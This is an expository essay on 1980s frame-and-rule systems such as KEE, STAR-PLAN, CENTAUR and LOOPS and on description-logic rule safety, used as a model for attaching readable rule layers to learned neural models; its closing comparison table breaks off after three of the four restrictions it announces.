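# Frames and rules as a model for attaching an inspectable rule layer to a learned model

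## What frames, rules and rule layers are

Frames and production rules are two ways of writing down knowledge so that a computer program can reason with it. A frame describes an object, or a class of objects, by listing its named attributes. A production rule is an if-then statement that the program applies to the facts it holds. Both are associated with expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, such as diagnosing faults in a satellite. In the 1980s several tools combined the two, including KEE (Knowledge Engineering Environment), which IntelliCorp released in 1983.

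Neural networks now read documents, hold conversations and take actions on computers, but nobody can open one and read off the rules it follows. Some designers therefore add a separate layer of explicit rules that people can read, check and change. KEE looks like a precedent, since it also combined two different ways of representing knowledge, one of which was if-then rules. How well the comparison holds depends on what the two parts are in each case.

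### Frames

Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, defined a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. A frame has slots to fill in, and each slot can have conditions on its contents, such as that the filler must be a person or an object of sufficient value. Slots normally come with default values, which can be replaced by better information about the case at hand.

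Minsky's paper was sketchy, and he apologised in it for proposing structures without the processes that would use them. The people who later built frame systems supplied the details. Nebel's *Frame-Based Systems* lists what those systems had in common: a hierarchy of frames, slots whose fillers someone must specify or the program must compute, and properties that lower frames inherit from higher ones.

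In a public library's system, for example, the frame for the class BOOKS has a slot for the loan period, with a default of 21 days, and a slot for the borrower. The borrower slot has two facets, which are properties of the slot itself: its value must belong to the class READERS, and it can hold at most one value. If a clerk enters a second borrower while the first still has the book, the system rejects the entry. NEW NOVELS is a subclass of BOOKS, and its frame changes only the loan period, to 7 days. Copy 12 is a member of NEW NOVELS. The program obtains by inheritance that copy 12 is a book, that it can have only one borrower and that it is due back after a week, so nobody has to enter these facts.

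### Production rules and chaining

Frames describe the library's stock, but they do not settle when to ask for a book back. Two rules could do that:

- If a copy has been out for longer than its loan period, then it is overdue.
- If a copy is overdue and another reader has reserved it, then the library recalls it.

A program can apply rules by starting from the facts or from a possible conclusion. *Rule-based systems* (Berwick, 2011), a set of MIT course notes, gives the steps for both. In forward chaining, which starts from the facts, the program compares all the rules with all the facts, discards matches whose conclusions it already holds, applies one of the remaining rules and adds its conclusion to the facts. It repeats these steps until nothing new follows. Suppose copy 12 has been out for nine days and a reader called Ana has reserved it. Nine days is more than seven, so the program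 adds the fact that copy 12 is overdue. Since the copy is now both overdue and reserved, the program then concludes that the library recalls it.

Backward chaining starts from a hypothesis, such as that the library should recall copy 12. The program first looks for a stored fact that confirms or refutes it. If there is none, the program finds a rule with that conclusion and checks each of the rule's conditions in the same way. Here it finds the reservation on file but nothing on whether the copy is overdue, so it goes back one more rule and compares the dates. Berwick's rule of thumb is to chain forward when all the facts are known and the goal is to find everything that follows from them, and backward when the facts lead to many conclusions but only one is of interest. A nightly run over the whole stock would chain forward, while a librarian's query about one copy would use backward chaining.

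The order in which rules apply can matter when some of them delete facts. Berwick notes that a system whose rules only add facts reaches the same result in any order, leaving aside endless loops and explicit stop commands. But if the library also had a rule that cancelled the reservations of readers with unpaid fines, and Ana had a fine, whether the library recalled copy 12 could depend on which rule ran first.

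### Why builders wanted both

In *The Role of Frame-Based Representation in Reasoning*, Fikes and Kehler (1985) wrote that a language for knowledge should let experts express what they know, let experts understand what the system holds, and let the system use that knowledge. They judged that no single language of the time did all three well, though they worked at IntelliCorp and had a product to defend.

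Experts could easily follow production rules, but rules were poor at defining terms and describing objects and the lasting relations between them. A library system built from rules alone would have to spell out in if-then form what a copy is, what a reader is and that every new novel is also a book. Frames could describe these things, but they offered no direct way to state declaratively (in statements rather than program code) how to use what they contained. Builders therefore attached procedures written in LISP, a programming language that few librarians or satellite engineers could read. A joined system used frames to define the vocabulary and rules to state how to use it.

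### What a learned model is

A learned model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training and not from written rules. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well. People therefore specify how models learn, but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The procedure does not require any particular number to stand for a concept such as "overdue" or "reserved".

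Such concepts are hard to find in a network after it has been trained. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes two obstacles to *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a network by its internal workings. The first is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. The second is that overlapping features interfere with one another, which makes it hard to predict what a change to the network will do.

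*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses more encouraging recent results from the research company Goodfire. Pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss (its measure of error) by only 2.9%, and most neurons turned out to have a single describable role. It is unknown whether the techniques would work on the leading laboratories' unpublished architectures. Even if they did, a list of well-labelled neurons is not yet a set of conditions and conclusions that someone could read, dispute and amend.

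The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from full explanation of models as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. For now, anyone who wants readable rules has to write them and attach them to the model.

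### Three ways of attaching rules

**The model supplies facts to the rules.** Suppose a reader writes to the library, "I'm afraid the dog got at the atlas." A language model can turn that sentence into a fact the rules can use, that the atlas is damaged, and the rule on damaged books then applies. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, calls this arrangement "Model as Sensor". In its version, the model must support every reported fact with a verbatim quotation, and the surrounding program checks that the quotation occurs in the source. A rule accepts the fact only if the quotation passes this check and a document of that kind can establish such a fact. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) mentions a similar pipeline for legal work, in which a language model converts legal text into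 facts for a program in the rule language Prolog.

**The rules check what the model proposes.** The model drafts an answer or an action, and the rules allow it, narrow it or refuse it with a reason. If an assistant proposes to waive a £40 fine and a rule caps waivers at £10, the waiver does not happen. Handschuh and colleagues call this "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" in their catalogue. The surrounding program carries out only what the rules allow. It returns refusals to the model, which can try something else until it reaches a fixed limit on steps.

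A rule layer is appealing partly because checking a proposed solution can take far less computation than finding one. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for symbolic components in neural systems, gives the example of a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Finding values that make the formula true may take a search that grows exponentially with its size, while checking one proposed set of values takes time proportional to the formula's length. A fallible model can therefore propose solutions for the rules to check. However, Handschuh and colleagues note that the rules limit what can happen without establishing whether an admitted proposal was the best available.

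**The rules shape the model during training.** One method adds a penalty to the training score whenever the model's output violates a logical formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, gives *semantic loss* as an example. Another method builds the formula into the network's structure. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the first method loss constraining and the second structural constraining. The structure remains in the network after training, whereas the penalty applies only during training. The penalty is also a soft constraint, which makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. Rules can also supply labelled examples and grade the model's answers. Handschuh and colleagues recommend keeping the same rules after training as an independent check, because otherwise nobody can consult them about a particular output.

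A single system can use any combination of these arrangements. For example, a library assistant could extract facts from a letter, apply rules to those facts to reach a decision, draft a reply and check the draft against another rule.

The research literature often sorts such systems by computer scientist Henry Kautz's taxonomy, which *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) summarises. A network that turns raw input into symbols for a reasoner is "Neuro | Symbolic". A symbolic program that calls a network as a subroutine is "Symbolic[Neuro]", and a network trained under symbolic rules is "Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro". These categories can overlap. Handschuh and colleagues list "Model as Sensor" as "Neuro | Symbolic" in their comparison table, but then describe all thirteen of their patterns as "Symbolic[Neuro]" because the rules in their engine always call the network.

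### Where the comparison with KEE breaks

People wrote both the frames and the rules of a KEE system in symbols. When a rule mentioned trucks, the word referred to a frame that a user could open and read. The system could hold false facts or describe trucks badly, but a person could find these errors, which were written in the same notation as everything else.

When the rule layer is attached to a learned model, the rule on damaged books still contains the readable word "damaged", but a network determines whether the word applies, so there is no definition to inspect. Determining from data, text or images whether a predicate such as "is damaged" holds in a given case is called grounding, and the difficulty of connecting symbols to what a network computes is called the *symbol grounding problem*. *Position* has the neural component provide the specification and the symbolic component ensure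 that the result satisfies it. The guarantee therefore begins only after the network has interpreted the situation. If the network has misinterpreted it, the symbolic component will apply the rules correctly to incorrect facts.

Minsky meant frames to address the problem of recognising objects. His 1974 paper is largely about vision, and it proposes a matching process that would try to fit a frame to a scene and look for another frame if the fit failed. Fikes and Kehler observed that most later work on frames had concentrated on structure instead. KEE inherited the slots and the hierarchy but offered little help in recognising an object such as a truck.

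### Seven properties of a rule layer

"Inspectable" can refer to several properties, and a rule layer can have some of them without the others. Each of the following has its own test.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Readable | Can someone who knows the subject, but not the program, explain what each rule requires? |
| Traceable | Does the record of a conclusion contain every fact and rule that led to it? |
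| Checkable for conflicts | Can a procedure find rules that contradict each other before anyone relies on them? |
| Editable with predictable effect | Can an editor tell in advance which decisions a changed rule will alter? |
| Binding on the output | When the rules forbid an output, does the system always withhold it? |
| Complete mediation | Does every relevant action pass through the rules, with no way round them? |
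| True to intended meaning | Does each predicate hold in the cases its author meant, and only in those? |

Readability is the second of Fikes and Kehler's requirements for a language for representing knowledge, and it is the easiest to meet. A policy written into a language model's instructions is readable, but Handschuh and colleagues list it as a failure pattern, "Prose Policy", because nobody can test the policy on its own or trace an answer to the sentence it followed.

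A trace can look complete when it is not. In one system that Handschuh and colleagues examined, a function outside the rules rewrote a model's verdicts before the rules received them. When a model could not be reached, the function recorded its answer as "yes". The rules used only the altered verdicts.

Explicit rules make faults easier to find. Handschuh and colleagues planted faults in rule sets of different sizes, and automatic checks caught every structural fault at every size. Language models reviewing the same logic as code or prompts found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases once there were 64 rules. Predicting the effects of an edit is harder, as Ana's cancelled reservation shows. An editor can run old cases through the changed rules and list the decisions that differ, but this tests only the cases somebody kept.

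Binding and complete mediation are easy to confuse. If the cap on waivers holds every time the assistant uses the waiver tool, the rule is binding there. But if the assistant can also write to the library's database, it can set the fine to zero without using the tool, so mediation is incomplete. A rule can also fail to bind because the program computes a check and logs the result but lets the action through regardless, which Handschuh and colleagues call a "Decorative Check".

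The learned half puts truth to intended meaning most at risk, and a system can pass every other test in the table and still lack it. In the example of the letter about the dog, the quotation appears word for word in the letter, and a reader's letter is a proper source for a report of damage. But the atlas was the reader's own, and the library has charged for a book that is undamaged on its shelf. Handschuh and colleagues concede that a plausible misreading like this passes every measurable check in their pattern, and that catching it takes a second reading by a person or a comparison with another source.

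## How KEE joined frames and rules

Fikes and Kehler describe KEE's frame language as able to draw some conclusions by itself. The rule language was built on top of it, so a condition in a rule could refer to anything a frame could hold. That made the rules short, but a person reading only the rules would miss much of the reasoning.

### Slots, checks and attached procedures

KEE connected its frames with two kinds of link. A member link recorded that TRUCK1 is a truck, and a subclass link recorded that every truck is a vehicle. English uses "is a" for both, but they behave differently. The class of trucks has a longest member, but TRUCK1 should not inherit that property just by belonging to the class.

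KEE therefore had two kinds of slot. A member slot described each member of a class, and an own slot described the thing the frame itself stood for. In the paper's example, the TRUCKS frame has member slots for HEIGHT and LENGTH and own slots for TALLEST and LONGEST. When someone links TRUCK1 to TRUCKS, HEIGHT and LENGTH become own slots of TRUCK1 for that truck's measurements, while TALLEST and LONGEST stay with the class.

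A slot's facets included its value class, which restricted what each value could be, and its cardinality, which set the minimum and maximum number of values. One figure in the paper shows an OWNER slot for TRUCK1 that allows at most one owner, who must be a man, must be a doctor or a lawyer, and must not be Fred. Paul is already the owner, so KEE would reject a second one. It would reject Fred even if the slot were empty, because the value class excludes him. KEE checked these constraints whenever someone changed a slot's values or facets, and it raised an error if one failed.

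The same facets also recorded partial knowledge. A frame for a man called John could record that he had three sisters, all doctors, without naming them. A minimum of 16 on a WHEELS slot recorded that a truck had at least 16 wheels, even if nobody had entered any individual wheels.

KEE frames got their behaviour from two standard kinds of attached procedure, methods and active values. A method was a LISP procedure stored in a slot, and it ran when another part of the program sent the frame a message naming that slot. For example, every truck could inherit a DIAGNOSE method for finding electrical faults. An active value was a procedure or a group of rules that ran when something read or changed a slot's value. One on the LOCATION slot redrew a map whenever a truck's recorded position changed. KEE also offered alarms built from active values, which called a user's function only when a value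 crossed a boundary the user had set.

Checks and active values were attached to the data rather than to the code that used it, so a programmer did not have to remember to call them before each change. Within the knowledge base, this comes close to complete mediation, at least for changes made through KEE's own functions.

### Rules stored as frames

Each rule in KEE was a frame. The paper's example rule belongs to the class TRUCK.CLASSIFICATION.RULES. The rule's EXTERNAL.FORM slot holds the text as its author typed it, in a form close to English. One condition is "?X HAS AT LEAST 10 WHEELS", where ?X stands for whichever object is under consideration. A parser, which was a method attached to the rule's frame, translated the text into separate conditions and conclusions and put them in other slots.

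Builders could add more slots to a rule's frame, such as slots for the reason behind the rule, a record of its use or the goals it served. An inspector would want all three, but KEE made them optional.

### The derivation for TRUCK1

The rule is that a truck belongs to the class BIG.NON.RED.TRUCKS if it weighs more than 10,000 pounds, has at least 10 wheels and is not red. Four frames supply the facts:

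- PHYSICAL.OBJECTS has a COLOR slot that can hold at most one value.
- TRUCKS is a subclass of PHYSICAL.OBJECTS, and its WHEELS slot has a minimum of 4.
- HUGE.GREY.TRUCKS is a subclass of TRUCKS. It sets the colour to grey and raises the minimum number of wheels to 16.
- TRUCK1 is a member of HUGE.GREY.TRUCKS. The only value entered for TRUCK1 itself is its weight, 15,000.

The rule has four conditions as typed. The parser turns them into five by splitting the weight condition into one that fetches the number and one that compares it. The rule interpreter then replaces ?X with TRUCK1 and queries the frames about each condition in turn.

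1. *TRUCK1 is a truck.* No link runs directly from TRUCK1 to TRUCKS. The frame system follows the member link to HUGE.GREY.TRUCKS and the subclass link from there to TRUCKS, so inheritance settles this condition.
2. *TRUCK1 has some weight.* This is a simple lookup, which returns 15,000.
3. *That weight is greater than 10,000.* The interpreter calls GREATERP, a LISP function that compares two numbers.
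4. *TRUCK1 has at least 10 wheels.* TRUCK1 inherits the minimum of 16, and the frame system reasons that anything with at least 16 wheels has at least 10. This takes both inheritance and cardinality reasoning.
5. *TRUCK1 is not red.* No frame contains this statement. TRUCK1 inherits the colour grey, and it also inherits the limit of one colour, so it cannot be red as well. Again the answer comes from inheritance and cardinality together.

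All five conditions hold, so KEE creates a member link from TRUCK1 to BIG.NON.RED.TRUCKS. TRUCK1 inherits the values and facets of that class's member slots through the link. Applying one rule can therefore add several facts that do not appear in the rule.

This conclusion could not have come from the frames alone, because a typical class description gives only necessary conditions for membership. Fikes and Kehler's example is a class of things owned by Paul, all of which are in Boston. From that description a program can conclude that a car in Chicago is not Paul's, but not that a car in Boston is. Rules supplied conditions sufficient to put an object in a class.

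### What an inspector would see

A reader of the rule's frame would clearly see what makes a truck big and not red, but not why TRUCK1 qualifies. A log of rule applications would have one entry, although three of the five conditions depended on inferences inside the frame system. Fikes and Kehler present this as an advantage because the rule's author did not have to write more rules about subclasses or about 16 being more than 10. They add that such built-in inferences run much faster than a rule interpreter, but they give no timings.

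A user could still read the parts that made up the hidden steps. A complete trace for TRUCK1 would have to include the links, the minimum of 16, the colour grey and the limit of one colour, and each was in a frame the user could open.

Predicting the effect of an edit is harder. Suppose somebody wants to record two-tone paintwork and raises the limit on COLOR in PHYSICAL.OBJECTS from one to two. Grey no longer excludes red, so the fifth condition loses its support, although nobody has changed the rule or TRUCK1. The person making the edit would have little reason to check a rule about trucks. Whether the system should then treat "TRUCK1 is red" as false or unknown depends on what negation and default values mean, and KEE had no formal definition of either.

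KEE also accepted any LISP function as a condition. This is harmless for GREATERP, but a function called ROADWORTHY could run to hundreds of lines or consult an outside database, and someone reading the rule would see only its name. Every predicate grounded by a learned model has the same problem, which in KEE was limited to these function conditions.

Value checks did not catch every misunderstanding. The paper's figures give automobile lengths in inches and truck lengths in metres, though both slots descend from the same slot of PHYSICAL.OBJECTS. A 180-inch car and a 12-metre truck would both pass their checks, but a rule that used GREATERP to find the longer vehicle would pick the car because 180 is greater than 12. Someone could inspect every part of that mistake but would still have to notice it.

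### STAR-PLAN

The TRUCK1 example has only one rule, but designers find it harder to understand how rules interact when there are many. To remedy this, Fikes and Kehler divided rules into classes and attached each class to the frames it concerned. A class of rules on trucks' electrical faults could run as a method, when a truck's frame received a DIAGNOSE message, or as an active value, when something requested the contents of the ELECTRICAL.FAULTS slot.

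Their main example was STAR-PLAN, a prototype that Ford Aerospace was building with KEE to help operators diagnose and correct satellite malfunctions. Its designers wanted both operators and diagnostic experts to understand what the system contained. They also wanted to add knowledge piecemeal as experts became available, and to keep most of a very large knowledge base inactive until it was needed.

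The designers first described a typical communications satellite as a taxonomy of parts, with attached procedures that simulated each part's behaviour. They then added two taxonomies of software "experts". A *guardian* watched over one component, and a *monitor* dealt with one type of problem. An incident would go roughly as follows:

1. At start-up, the system creates a guardian for each component, and the guardian places alarms on slots in the model of the satellite.
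2. A reading sets off an alarm, which activates the guardian. The guardian runs its own class of diagnostic rules, typically 10 to 20 of them. They chain forward from the abnormal readings.
3. If the rules establish that there is a problem, the guardian creates a monitor for that type of problem. The monitor can set alarms of its own, and it then pauses for a fixed period.
4. When the period ends, the monitor usually chains backward, testing specific hypotheses about the problem. It then either pauses again or makes a recommendation to the operator.
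5. Once the monitor's rules conclude that the problem is over, the monitor removes its alarms and deletes itself.

The two directions fit Berwick's rule of thumb. The guardian starts before the fault has been identified, so it infers everything it can, whereas the monitor starts with a short list of possible faults. STAR-PLAN's rules did not have to be binding, because it advised a human operator who could ignore them.

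Fikes and Kehler's paper documents the design very well. They print enough of the frames and the rule for anyone to redo the TRUCK1 derivation by hand. But the paper does not show how well the design worked in practice. They worked for KEE's maker, STAR-PLAN was still under development when they wrote, and they report no measurements of diagnostic accuracy, the effort of changing a rule, or whether operators understood the rules. Their claim that small rule classes are easier to create and debug is plausible, but they did not test it.

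Within about a year, Ford's team moved from multiple rule-based experts to causal reasoning over a model of the satellite's parts, as Siemmens, Golden and Ferguson (1986) describe in *StarPlan II*. One reason, according to Toth-Fejel and Heher in *Temporal and Contextual Knowledge in Model-Based Expert Systems*, was that preliminary calculations had put the number of rules needed for satellite diagnosis at more than 100,000. Grouped into classes of 10 to 20 rules, these would form between 5,000 and 10,000 classes, too many for anyone to keep in mind, although an expert could still read any one of them.

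Toth-Fejel and Heher also doubted that dividing up the rules would help for long. A rule's conditions have to specify the context in which it applies, so they get longer as the knowledge base grows, and partitioning "only delays the inevitable". Both writers worked for Ford and were presenting its replacement tool, Paragon, so they were not neutral. They do not show how they calculated the 100,000.

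Paragon still used some if-then conditions. An expert described each component's states, such as a battery's charging and discharging, and the conditions for passing from one state to another. Toth-Fejel and Heher concede that these conditions resemble the premises of rules. Unlike a rule's premises, though, a condition could refer only to the component's own attributes or to those that an explicit causal link passed to it, a restriction they call the principle of locality. They admit that experts could find this very frustrating, but it limited how far the effects of an edit could spread unseen.

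Heher and Pownall report in *StarPlan* that the rebuilt prototype resolved every anomaly they tried. In their main example, a solar wing has stopped tracking the sun because its power source has failed. The program sends a command to track, then a command to rotate the wing manually, and neither works. It then switches on the backup power and resends the tracking command, which succeeds. The tests used a simulation into which the designers had built the faults, and the prototype covered only the satellite's electrical power subsystem. Still, the description of the satellite's parts remained central through the redesign, while the free-standing diagnostic rules did not.

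### CENTAUR and LOOPS

Other groups had joined frames and rules before Fikes and Kehler wrote, and they divided the work differently. Aikins's *A Representation Scheme Using Both Frames and Rules* presents CENTAUR, a program that interpreted tests of lung function. CENTAUR grew out of problems with PUFF, an earlier program that used only rules. In CENTAUR, the frames directed the reasoning. Each disease had a frame, called a prototype, that listed the measurements typical of it. Each measurement could have a list of rules for working out its value. Other rules suggested diseases to consider, refined the diagnosis or summarised the results.

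In a sample consultation that Aikins prints, the patient's forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out forcibly, is 81% of the predicted value, which suggests normal lungs. The flow rate in the middle of the breath is only 12% of the predicted value, which suggests obstructive airways disease. CENTAUR compares the data with both prototypes. Five readings conflict with normal lungs, and the score for that hypothesis drops to −699 on a scale from −1000 to 1000, while obstructive disease scores 990. The program then determines the severity, followed by the subtype, and concludes that the patient has severe obstructive disease of the asthma type.

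This is much closer to the matching process Minsky proposed for frames than KEE's truck example is. But CENTAUR's matching did not extend to perception, since a person typed in the measurements.

One of CENTAUR's rules shows why it helps to be able to read them. Under this rule, there is strong evidence of severe obstruction if flow is below 20% and capacity is above 80%, or if flow is below 15% and capacity is below 80%. The sample patient, with a flow of 12% and a capacity of 81%, fits the first case. At a capacity of 79% the patient would fit the second, but at exactly 80% the patient would fit neither, and the rule would not apply. Another rule may have covered this gap, but a doctor with no training in programming could notice it and ask whether one did.

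CENTAUR stored its rules in a dialect of LISP and generated from them the English version the doctor would have read. KEE did the reverse, translating the author's text into an internal form. In both systems, the text people read matched the rules the program ran only if the translator was correct.

LOOPS, developed at Xerox, combined rules and objects with active values and ordinary procedures. *Knowledge Programming in Loops* (Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues, 1983) describes a design in which each of the four could call on the others. A set of rules was an object, it could serve as another object's method, and an active value could trigger it. The rule language also kept dependency trails, which helped explain conclusions. Strobe, a similar system at the oil-services company Schlumberger, went further than KEE in making its checks readable. *Representation in Knowledge-Based Systems* (Smith,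 1985) shows a constraint stored as an object with its own condition and action. It reports an error if a value is not on a list of permitted candidates, such as the six continents, excluding Antarctica, allowed for an oil well's location.

The similarity of these designs is weak evidence that they were right, because the field was tiny and its members read one another's work. Stefik and colleagues cite an estimate that only about sixty people in the world had high-level expertise in building such systems, and they thank Fikes for commenting on drafts of their paper.

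They do report one trial with users, a three-day course in LOOPS that fifty people took in 1983. The students were computing and other professionals, many from research laboratories and AI companies. Each started with a small working program that drove trucks around a game board, buying and selling goods, and extended it. Almost everyone learned enough to complete a small system, but no comparison group used rules alone. The organisers also chose trucking because everyone already knew something about it, so the students could skip the slow work of getting knowledge from an expert.

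## Formal results on joining a class hierarchy to rules

KEE's conclusion that TRUCK1 was not red depended on what a slot, a default and the word "not" meant. Nebel notes in *Frame-Based Systems* that the builders of frame systems defined inheritance only by what their programs did. A user who suspected a mistake so had no independent standard for judging the program. Logicians began to supply one, and found that joining two systems can remove important properties that each has on its own.

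### Frames as logic, and the trouble with defaults

Patrick Hayes argued in 1980 that most of what frames offered was "just a new syntax for parts of first order logic", the standard formal language for statements about all or some objects. In this logic, the frame TRUCKS becomes a predicate of one object, Truck(x), and the OWNER slot becomes a predicate of two, hasOwner(x, y). A subclass link becomes a statement such as "every truck is a physical object". A conclusion follows if it is true in every situation where the statements are true, so what follows does not depend on any particular program.

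The translation into first-order logic leaves out attached LISP procedures. It also fits defaults badly, because a default conclusion is withdrawn when better information contradicts it, but in first-order logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, objected to languages that let users cancel inherited properties freely. Cancelling makes it easy to record a three-legged elephant, but it rules out composite descriptions, whose meaning comes from their parts. If a member of KEE's class HUGE.GREY.TRUCKS could cancel both its colour and its minimum of 16 wheels, a user could enter a red truck with four wheels and no check would fail. Membership would then guarantee nothing about a truck, and a program could not recognise members by their properties, because the class would require none.

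### KRYPTON

Brachman had already worked on a remedy. *KRYPTON* (Brachman, Fikes and Levesque, 1983) described a system with separate languages for definitions and assertions. The definitions, in the TBox, were the equivalent of noun phrases, such as "a person with at least 3 children". The system could infer from the structure of the phrases alone that such a person is also a person with at least 1 child. The assertions, in the ABox, were sentences, such as "Every person with at least 3 children owns a car". If that sentence were false, the noun phrase in it would still mean the same thing.

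KRYPTON users could add definitions or assertions and ask questions about either, but they could not open the underlying data structures as a KEE user could open a frame. KRYPTON's specification therefore did not depend on its implementation. But most of the questions Brachman and colleagues had settled on so far had yes-or-no answers, and they admitted that users would also need ways to get information out of a definition.

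The ABox could also infer facts about objects nobody had entered. If Smith owns only cows and one of Smith's animals has escaped into the field, then there is a cow in the field, even though that cow has no record. Unnamed objects like this one cause much of the trouble described below.

Even reasoning with the definitions could require a lot of computation. Without an operator for phrases like "a child who is a man", which defines "son", the designers expected to compare two definitions in polynomial time, which grows relatively slowly with their size. With the operator, the comparison became as hard as proving theorems in propositional logic, which an author could not tell from the word "son".

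### Description logics

Description logics are a family of languages that grew out of this work. Each has a fixed set of operators, called constructors, for building class descriptions. An author can use them to define a parent as a person with some child, and a grandmother as a woman with some child who is a parent. A reasoner can then establish that every grandmother is a parent. Most description logics are decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. *Frame-Based Systems* reports that reasoning with definitions is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case) even in the weakest of these logics. It also reports that moderately expressive ones worked well enough in practice for AT&T to use them daily to configure products. One description logic underlies OWL-DL, a World Wide Web Consortium language for ontologies, which are sets of class descriptions, usually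 with facts about individuals.

### Why recursive rules cause undecidability

Nebel and von Luck (1988) pointed out that a hybrid system needs a precise meaning for the relation between its parts, as well as for each part. CARIN, a family of languages designed by Alon Levy and Marie-Christine Rousset, relates its parts by letting rules use an ontology's classes and relations in their conditions. The rules are Horn rules, which have any number of conditions and a single conclusion. They are also function-free, so they cannot construct new objects.

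Whether reasoning stays decidable depends on whether the rules are recursive, meaning that some predicate depends on itself. For example, "ancestor" is recursive if the rules say that a parent is an ancestor and that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. *Combining Horn rules and description logics in CARIN* (1998) gives a complete reasoning procedure for non-recursive rules joined to ALCNR, a fairly expressive description logic. With recursive rules, the same combination is undecidable. In *The Limits on Combining Recursive Horn Rules with Description Logics*, Levy and Rousset (1996) showed that any one of several core constructors is enough to cause undecidability.

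If the rules are not recursive, a program can replace each intermediate predicate with the conditions that establish it, and after finitely many replacements it has a finite list of patterns to look for. The recursive ancestor rules produce an infinite list, because an ancestor may be any number of parent links away.

That would do no harm if there were finitely many objects, since the program could try the rules on all of them. But an ontology can imply the existence of objects that nobody has entered. In *Query Answering for OWL-DL with Rules*, Motik, Sattler and Studer (2005) use the example that every person has a father who is a person. If Peter is a person, then Peter has a father, who has a father, and so on forever. A reasoner for the ontology alone can replace this infinite chain with a finite loop, because description logic statements connect objects only in tree-like patterns.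 Recursive rules can relate any two objects on the chain, however far apart, so the reasoner can no longer safely make that replacement.

Such rules can describe a computer at work. The fathers in the chain can stand both for moments in time and for the squares of a memory tape. A fact about two of them can then record that at moment x, square y holds a 1, and recursive rules can specify how the tape at each moment follows from the tape at the moment before. A procedure that could always determine whether "the program has stopped" follows from these rules could also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

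A particular knowledge base may still cause no trouble, but its builders cannot count on the reasoner to finish, even if every rule and class description is readable. If the reasoner has run for an hour without an answer, they still don't know whether the conclusion follows.

One way to restore decidability is to remove the offending constructors from the logic, and Levy and Rousset identified a largest subset of ALCNR that remains decidable with recursive rules. The other way is to restrict the rules. CARIN does this with role-safety, which Lisi (2012) describes in *Learning Onto-Relational Rules with Inductive Logic Programming*. Role-safety requires that whenever a condition uses a relation from the ontology, such as hasOwner(x, y), at least one of its variables also occurs in a condition whose predicate does not come from the ontology.

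### DL-safety and the unnamed owner

Motik and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, DL-safety, which requires every variable in a rule to occur in a non-ontology condition in the rule's body (its if-part). Each variable can then stand only for an individual that somebody has entered by name. The ontology language and the rule language both keep their full power, and DL-safety restricts only how they interact.

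Suppose that the TRUCK1 knowledge base has no owner on record for the truck, and that it contains the following:

- Ontology: every truck has some owner, and TRUCK1 is a truck.
- Rule: Owned(x) ← hasOwner(x, y). In words, x is Owned if x has some owner y.

With no restriction, Owned(TRUCK1) follows, because the rule requires only that somebody own the truck. Somebody does in every situation compatible with the ontology, though the owner may be a different person in each.

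The rule is not DL-safe, however, because x and y occur only in hasOwner, which belongs to the ontology. The standard repair is to add a predicate from outside the ontology that is true of every individual on record:

- Owned(x) ← hasOwner(x, y), Named(x), Named(y)

If the only individuals on record are TRUCK1 and PAUL, the program can try only those two as values of y, and the ontology does not imply that either owns the truck. In some compatible situations the owner is a person with no record, so the rule's conditions fail and Owned(TRUCK1) no longer follows. If a clerk enters Paul as the owner, the conclusion follows again.

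Motik and colleagues suggest reading such rules with the added phrase "where the identity of all objects is known". The repaired rule therefore means that a thing is Owned if its owner is on record, which is not what the shorter rule means. A reader who does not know what Named is for could easily miss the change.

In this case the author could recover the conclusion by moving the rule into the ontology, as an axiom that anything with an owner is Owned. Some other rules cannot be moved this way. For example, Motik and colleagues define a bad child as a grandchild who hates a sibling. This rule links two children and their parent in a triangle, which a description logic cannot express. In its DL-safe form, the rule applies to Cain, who hates Abel, because the ontology names their father, Adam. It does not apply to Romulus, who hates Remus, because the ontology includes only the fact that they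 share a father, not his name.

Running the ontology first and the rules afterwards can also miss conclusions, even when the rules are DL-safe. Suppose the record shows that either Paul or Ana owns TRUCK1, but not which. The DL-safe rule applies in both cases, so TRUCK1 is Owned. But neither "Paul owns TRUCK1" nor "Ana owns TRUCK1" follows from the ontology, so a program that passed only the ontology's definite conclusions to the rules would not derive that TRUCK1 is Owned. Motik and colleagues make the same point with Oedipus, who is either a good child or a bad child, and is a child in both cases.

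The proof that DL-safe rules are decidable replaces their variables with named individuals in every possible way. The resulting set of rules is finite but can be very large. With 100 names, a rule with three variables has a million instances. Motik and colleagues call this procedure "hopelessly inefficient" and give a more practical one for a slightly smaller logic.

The rule about owners was never a threat to decidability by itself. It is not recursive, so CARIN could answer the query without any safety condition. DL-safety excludes it because the test applies to each rule separately, whatever the other rules are. Heymans, de Bruijn and colleagues (2007), in *Guarded Hybrid Knowledge Bases*, proposed another test, which requires one condition, the guard, to contain all of a rule's variables. The guard may come from the ontology. The four restrictions treat the unnamed owner differently:

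| Restriction on the rules | Requirement | Is TRUCK1 Owned? |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | No predicate depends on itself | Yes |
| Role-safety | Each condition using an ontology relation shares a variable with a non-ontology condition | Yes, if Named(x) is added |
| DL-safety | Every variable occurs in a non-ontology condition | No |
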